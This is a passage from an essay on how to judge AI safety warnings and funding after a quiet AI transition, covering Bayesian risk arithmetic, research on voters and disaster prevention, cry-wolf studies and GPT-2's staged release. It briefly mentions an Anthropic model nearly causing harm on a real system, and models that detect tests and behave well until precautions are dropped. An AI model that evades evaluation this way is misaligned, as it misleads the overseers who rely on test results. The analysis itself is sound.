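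Nobody knows which figure is closest. Some people in the field also deserve less of the blame for speeding up AI development than others, since a researcher who joined in 2024 had nothing to do with founding OpenAI. And if the race can no longer be undone, the field's past part in accelerating it is no argument against safety work now.

Restrictions also do harm, whether or not the danger was real. A 1998 American law made it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted material, in some cases even where the copying itself was legal. Critics say the law discouraged computer security research and did little to stop piracy. A badly designed AI law could delay useful medicines or entrench a few large companies while adding very little safety.

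In the example, the precautions may have been justified even though a quiet outcome leaves about a 66% chance that they prevented nothing. Before the outcome, an undecided observer would have put the risk at 40.5% without precautions and 10.5% with them. Most people would give up a great deal for that reduction, but not an unlimited amount, and not for precautions that didn't contribute to it.

People who warned of failures should also lose credit for those that disappeared when somebody tested for them, as happened with the Y2K warnings about embedded chips. Something similar can happen with AI when researchers look for a predicted training failure in small models and then in realistic ones, and it becomes rarer or vanishes. People tend to forget these misses and remember the hits. In computer security, for example, they admire the expert who predicted a break-in but don't notice the company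 that wasn't attacked.

The remedy is to keep a list of every proposed failure and the result of each test for it. The list would need care, since a failure like skilled deception may be absent from today's models only because they aren't yet capable of it.

### A climb to Armageddon

*AI Safety* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, makes the stranger charge that safety measures may make the eventual disaster worse by succeeding for a while. In their analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would break her neck instead of an ankle.

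The argument about AI, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present as a puzzle, has the same structure. Suppose a serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen sooner or later. Suppose also that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors challenge anyone who dislikes this conclusion to say which step is wrong.

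Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies: safety might improve faster than the danger grows, people might limit the damage when a failure comes, or the wider consequences might outweigh a worse first failure. They doubt all three. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions. Each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, like hitting a smaller bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

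The weakest step is the assumption that failure is certain. Under H, precautions make a catastrophe a quarter as likely, so they would do more harm than good only if they also made any catastrophe that still happened more than four times as bad. That is possible, since human extinction is far more than four times as bad as an accident that kills a million people. But an early accident helps only if it makes people stop or change course, because otherwise they suffer the smaller disaster and then the larger one.

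Cappelen and colleagues see this problem and illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Saving the village means the first successful attack will be bigger, but it would be absurd to let the villagers die for that reason. They answer that the case of AI is less clear-cut, because an early disaster might lead people to guard against larger ones. They also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and so reach a dangerous level sooner.

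Some safety work does resemble the chalk, since a company can spend what it earns from a well-behaved chatbot on more powerful models. A test that leads a company to withdraw a dangerous model is different, because it stops the climb. To divide the credit, it therefore helps to ask whether each measure slowed development, left its speed unchanged, or allowed it to go faster. A transition without a single failure on this scale would be evidence against the argument's first step, although a determined believer could always answer that AI development isn't finished.

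### What skeptics could earn credit for

Quiggin complained that the Y2K skeptics got "vindication, but no credit". The same could happen to AI skeptics, and some of them would deserve no credit. Many of the people who warned of disaster also thought a quiet outcome was more likely, so expecting one is no great achievement. Credit should go to skeptics who made claims that those people disputed at the time and that later evidence supported.

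A skeptic might name a precaution that developers could safely drop, and be proved right when some of them drop it. Quiggin did something similar when he argued for "fix on failure". A skeptic who predicted that a feared failure would disappear in realistic tests should get credit if it does, and more if they helped run the tests. Those who trusted ordinary precautions could say which ones, so that investigators can check whether routine filters and usage limits or purpose-built safeguards stopped the worst incidents. Skeptics who correctly forecast a restriction's drawbacks also deserve credit for that forecast, even if the danger turns out to have been real.

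Skeptics can deserve blame even after a quiet outcome, just as a drunk driver does after getting home safely. Suppose H is true and a skeptic persuades governments and companies to abandon safety research, raising the risk from 20% to 40%. The transition still has a 60% chance of being quiet, and if it is, most people will conclude the skeptic was right.

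## Trust and funding after a quiet outcome

After a quiet transition, governments and donors would have to decide whom to believe about the next danger and whether to keep paying for precautions, probably long before historians agreed on who deserved the credit. Weather agencies and disaster planners have faced similar decisions for decades, and researchers have measured how people respond when a feared harm doesn't arrive.

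### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. The paper separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection.

Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, even though they estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Politicians behaved as these incentives would suggest. The federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar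 of relief before the 1988 election, and 5 cents before the 2004 election.

People who warn about AI might use the preparedness paradox to explain why voters ignore spending on preparation, since voters can't see the damage it prevented. Healy and Malhotra list this as a possible reason but didn't test it directly, and some of their other results suggest that voters may simply like receiving checks. Relief spending gained votes only when it went to individuals, and voters ignored it when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris.

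A vivid disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern, though the questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller. Healy and Malhotra suspect that airport security received too much money after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases people had already seen the disaster happen, whereas a quiet AI transition would leave them with nothing comparable to remember.

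Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that fully rational voters could neglect prevention. In their mathematical model, politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Voters are certain that officials underspend on prevention, but re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an official who spent more. Distrust makes this reasonable, because money spent on a danger nobody has seen is easy to waste or steer toward friends. If distrust is the problem, officials would have to let voters check where the money went, because explaining that prevention works wouldn't solve it.

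Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. A second survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid-19, gave similar results. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

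The researchers told respondents exactly what each governor had done, which real voters seldom know. Both sets of results could therefore be correct, because people may approve of prevention when they hear about it but rarely do. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their voters care more about relief, which would give legislators little reason to publicize prevention.

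The two teams interpret the same vote differently. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved about $4 billion of borrowing for flood control. Healy and Malhotra attribute this to Katrina, which supporters mentioned in their ballot argument. Gilens and colleagues point out that in a poll two weeks before the vote, about 60% of likely voters who had made up their minds supported the measure, which suggests that people who favor prevention in surveys also vote for it. They found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine, slightly above the usual rate, but the sample is small and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

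Officials may be able to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the president's party did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. The counties weren't a random sample, so something else may explain the difference. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was later credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

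### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

If the public decides that the AI warnings were a false alarm, it may ignore the next warning. Much of the evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from tornado warnings, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false, even after adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, because the extra false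 alarms would cancel the benefit.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no cry-wolf effect. The share of false warnings in a respondent's county didn't predict whether they said they had taken shelter or gathered supplies after a warning. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and people in counties with more false alarms didn't guess higher. Respondents mostly expected to feel relieved and grateful after a false alarm.

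An earlier national survey that Lim and colleagues discuss found that people with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though people in that survey too misjudged the local rate. It is hard to see how people could become complacent about a rate they don't know, but perhaps they react to a few memorable disappointments without keeping count. Deaths are also better evidence than people's own reports of what they did, although counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

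Experiments avoid that problem. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the participants were 354 psychology students who could win prize money. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Students followed their computer adviser less often if 68% of its recommendations to salt were wrong than if 64% were. The effect was moderate, and lowering the rate slightly below 64% made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of a freeze improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

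The students who stopped listening made a mistake. Although 68% of the warnings were false, a freeze followed the other 32%, so ignoring a warning cost about $1,600 on average, compared with $1,000 for salting. At these prices, the advice was worth following unless more than 80% of the warnings were false. Someone who warns of a severe disaster can be wrong most of the time and still deserve attention, provided the precaution is a small enough burden compared with the disaster.

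More recent experiments have also found that false alarms somewhat reduce people's trust in warnings or their response to them. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly assigned people in Britain to receive accurate or unreliable forecasts of extreme seasons. In one group, more than half of the warnings were expected to be false, about twice the share in the group with accurate forecasts. Its members later paid less for protection after a warning, but the probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect. Von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues (2025), in *Check or reject?*, had people use a fire-warning app for two weeks, and false alarms reduced their trust in it and their intention to keep using it.

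These studies suggest that warners would lose some, but not all, of the public's trust after a quiet transition. The comparison with weather is limited, though, because a tornado warning can't prevent a tornado. When no tornado appears, everyone can see that the warning was false, but after a quiet transition the public would have no simple way to tell whether the warnings were false or had prompted work that prevented the harm.

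### Near misses that feel like successes

A quiet transition would probably include near misses, and people often draw the wrong lesson from those. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organizations learn from obvious failures but treat near misses as successes. In one of their experiments, all participants saw the same data on past failures, and one group also read about near misses. That group tended to make riskier choices because the danger felt smaller to them, even though the calculated risk had not changed.

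Feeling safer is sometimes reasonable, because surviving ten storms is some evidence that a system is sturdy. It is a mistake when only chance prevented harm. In later experiments with another researcher, Dillon and Tinsley found that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond. People became complacent if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

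AI companies can describe their own incidents as safety successes or as near misses. When Anthropic's research model backed out of a real system, the session looked like a success for safety training, and only replays showed that a small disaster had nearly happened. Few companies would publish such replays, and an outside investigator would need access to the model to run them.

### GPT-2 and the fear of crying wolf

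AI companies have already had one famous apparent false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release.

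Many researchers thought OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was absurd or a publicity stunt. Someone on Reddit's machine-learning forum mockingly asked whether to withhold a program that recognizes handwritten digits, a standard exercise for beginners, for fear of misuse. In August 2019, two graduate students built their own version of GPT-2 using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

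Critics fairly mocked OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself, which was too clumsy to do much damage. As of 2026, the rest of the warning looks more accurate. People do use GPT-2's successors to produce spam, fake articles and impersonations in bulk, and AI companies now routinely test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. OpenAI's caution also had little downside, since it delayed the full model by only nine months. But nobody can say how much the episode should lower our trust in OpenAI's judgment, because the company never said how likely it thought serious misuse was.

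Since 2023, people on AI safety researchers' forums have worried about crying wolf. If they call each new model a possible catastrophe and each one turns out harmless, the public may stop listening before a dangerous one arrives. Others reply that waiting for certainty would mean warning too late, and that the wolf in the fable does eventually come.

Both arguments make sense, and warners can satisfy both by specifying which systems they mean. "This model could kill us all" fails within a year if the model is harmless, while "Models that can run a company without supervision will be dangerous unless we can check their motives" can't be settled until such models exist. But warners could use statements like the second to put off any test indefinitely, so they would also need to say how the public will know that such a model has arrived and what they will admit if it turns out to be harmless.

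So far, the public doesn't seem to have tired of the warnings. Seven years after GPT-2, 64% of respondents in the September 2026 poll that Carl Franzen cited still thought AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. That is hard to reconcile with a strong cry-wolf effect, even allowing for complaints about the pollster's questions. But the poll was taken in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news, and such concern can fade quickly, as it did in New Orleans. Worry also doesn't imply trust, since someone can fear AI and still suspect the people who warn about it of exaggerating.

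### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then still at the White House, attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex, in which the armed forces and weapons makers shared an interest in high spending. Applied to AI, it suggests that donors, institutes and researchers depend on the public staying afraid.

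This kind of suspicion could make Gailmard and Patty's voters punish spending on prevention. It has some basis. A few wealthy donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, and an institute set up to study a danger has little reason to report that the danger has gone away. Martyn Thomas conceded that some suppliers of Y2K repairs had exaggerated that threat.

However, those suppliers were selling repairs for real faults, so a financial interest doesn't make a warning false. AI companies and their investors also stand to make far more money if the public feels safe than safety institutes could raise from public fear. Worried donors have also funded some fair tests. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 exercise that barely changed the skeptics' views, a result that was unhelpful for fundraising.

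After a quiet outcome, the skeptics' case against safety institutes would become more persuasive, whether or not it was correct, because the institutes would still be asking for money to prevent something that never happened. The institutes would reply that their work had prevented it, but they would say the same if their work had been useless. An institute can answer the skeptics convincingly only with evidence that someone who distrusts it can check, and it has to start collecting that evidence before the outcome is known.

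### Should the funding continue?

Suppose the transition has been quiet and a second period is coming in which AI will be just as dangerous as before. In the invented example, an observer who began undecided now gives L (a 1% risk either way) about 55% and H (80% without precautions, 20% with them) about 45%. Weighting each risk by these probabilities gives the overall chance of catastrophe in the second period:

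no precautions: (0.553 × 1%) + (0.447 × 80%) = 36.3%

same precautions: (0.553 × 1%) + (0.447 × 20%) = 9.5%

The observer now thinks the risk was probably small all along, but dropping the precautions would still nearly quadruple the chance of catastrophe. The observer expected precautions to remove 30 percentage points of risk before the first period and still expects them to remove 26.8 after it, so the quiet outcome has reduced their value by only about a tenth.

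Governments rarely have to choose between keeping all precautions and dropping them all. They are more likely to consider cutting safety research while companies keep taking precautions for commercial reasons. With that cut, the risk under H would be 40%, and the observer's overall estimate would be 18.4%. The research therefore lowers the estimated risk by 8.9 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from all the precautions together.

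A skeptic has two good replies. Precautions have costs, and the result depends heavily on the even odds at the start, which nobody has justified. A skeptic who began with only 5% for H gets very different figures from the same quiet outcome:

| | Began at 50% for H | Began at 5% for H |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H after one quiet period | 45% | 4.1% |
| Risk in the next period without precautions | 36.3% | 4.2% |
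| Risk if only safety research ends | 18.4% | 2.6% |
| Risk with all the precautions | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Points removed by all the precautions | 26.8 | 2.4 |

This skeptic values the precautions about an eleventh as much as the undecided observer does. Suppose a government considers them so burdensome that it will keep them only if they remove at least 10 points of risk. By that standard, the undecided observer would keep them and the skeptic would drop them. The dividing line is a starting probability for H of about 20%, which is well within the range where sensible people disagree.

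A bar of 10 points is very high, though. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, removing 2.4 points of risk would save roughly 240,000 lives on average, and most governments would pay a great deal for that. The skeptic's reply therefore succeeds only if the precautions are extremely costly or the starting probability is much lower than 5%. Some skeptics do start much lower. If they started at 0.1%, the precautions would remove about 0.05 points of risk and save about 5,000 lives on average, which might justify some cheap measures but not a large sacrifice.

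Precautions may also achieve less than assumed under H. If they had lowered the risk under H only from 80% to 70%, a quiet outcome would have been unlikely under H, and the undecided observer would now give H a probability of just 23%. Keeping the same precautions would then lower the observer's estimate of the risk by only 2.3 percentage points. If warners call the existing safety work feeble, that may be a good argument for better safety work, but it is a poor argument for renewing the same grants.

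The calculation also assumes that the second period is as dangerous as the first. People who warned about AI would expect later systems to be more capable and therefore more dangerous. Skeptics would answer that people will have gained experience and better tools for catching mistakes. Either could be right, and a funder who assumes that the danger stays constant is also taking a position.

Waiting for more quiet periods is a poor way to settle the matter. With a bar of 10 points, the undecided observer would keep precautions in place until eight periods in a row had been quiet. If H is true, the world has only about a 17% chance of getting through eight such periods without a catastrophe.

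### What funders and warners can do now

Warners could state their forecasts as conditional probabilities, one with specified precautions and one without. A believer in H would publish both figures, 80% without the precautions and 20% with them. If the precautions were then taken and the transition was quiet, everyone would know to judge the 20% forecast, and the warner couldn't choose a convenient number afterwards. Paul Christiano's pair of estimates from 2020, with and without a concerted effort, came close to this. Another reason to state probabilities is that people in the road-salting experiment followed advice more readily when they could see how likely a freeze was.

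The weakness is that only one of the two worlds will exist. The 80% forecast would never be tested, so a warner could make it as frightening as they liked without risking their reputation. They would also have to define the precautions precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether people had taken them, and people tend to take real precautions only partly. If four of six companies admit outside evaluators, but two of those four withhold their best models, neither forecast clearly applies. Reporters may also leave out the conditions, as they left out OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2.

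Companies and safety institutes could record the faults they find and fix. A useful entry would include what the fault was, who found it, whether ordinary product testing would have caught it, and what the system did when testers let the fault run in a sealed environment. The last two details matter most. Few people recorded them for Y2K faults, which helps explain why the dispute over Y2K has lasted. With AI, investigators can often replay a session many times, as Anthropic did.

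A log can also mislead. If funding depends on it, institutes will fill it with trivial faults, while companies that fear lawsuits will leave out serious ones. The simulated consequences of a fault are only as accurate as the simulation. Outsiders could check a random sample of the entries for exaggeration, but they would need access to a company's own records to find what it had left out, and few companies will grant that access unless a law requires it.

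Funders could commit to an evaluation before they know how the transition turns out. A government might set aside 1% of its AI safety spending for a review on a fixed date, name the reviewers in advance, include at least one skeptic and one person who has warned about AI risk, and require them to publish their disagreements. Neither Australia nor the United States did this for Y2K.

A later government can cancel a promised review, as the Bush administration canceled Project Impact, and a quiet outcome makes canceling easy because nobody is demanding answers. Paying the money into an independent trust at the start would help. Even a well-funded review couldn't observe what would have happened without precautions, so it would probably end with a range of estimates, and politicians on each side could quote whichever end suited them.

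The most demanding commitment is to say in advance which results would justify cuts. In the example, lightly safeguarded systems that could do great harm had a 90% chance of behaving well under L and a 30% chance under H. Suppose funders agree to test whether such systems behave well, and keep the 10-point bar. After a quiet transition, one good result would lower the precautions' value for the undecided observer from 26.8 points to 12.7, and a second, independent one would lower it to 4.9, which is below the bar. Two good results would therefore do more to justify cuts than seven more quiet periods.

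Skeptics can commit to the same test. For the skeptic who began at 5% for H, one bad result would raise the value of the precautions from 2.4 points to about 14, which is enough to justify funding them. These two people disagree about whether to fund the precautions today, but they could both sign an agreement to cut them after two good results and restore them after one bad one. They can do this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, as long as they agree on what the results would mean. Getting real skeptics and warners to agree on that would be hard, since those in the 2023 exercise mostly didn't.

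The test also has to be fair. A model that can detect the test may behave well until the precautions are gone, so good results would be almost no reason for cuts. Companies that want lighter rules might also train their models to pass. And two tests of similar models made by the same company aren't independent, so a second good result would add much less evidence than it does in the calculation.

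For these reasons, it would be safer to make cuts in stages, the way the rules on gene splicing were relaxed after Asilomar. Funders would also have to keep enough researchers in the field to reverse a cut, because researchers who lose their grants find other work, and a government that needs them a year later may not be able to hire them back in time.
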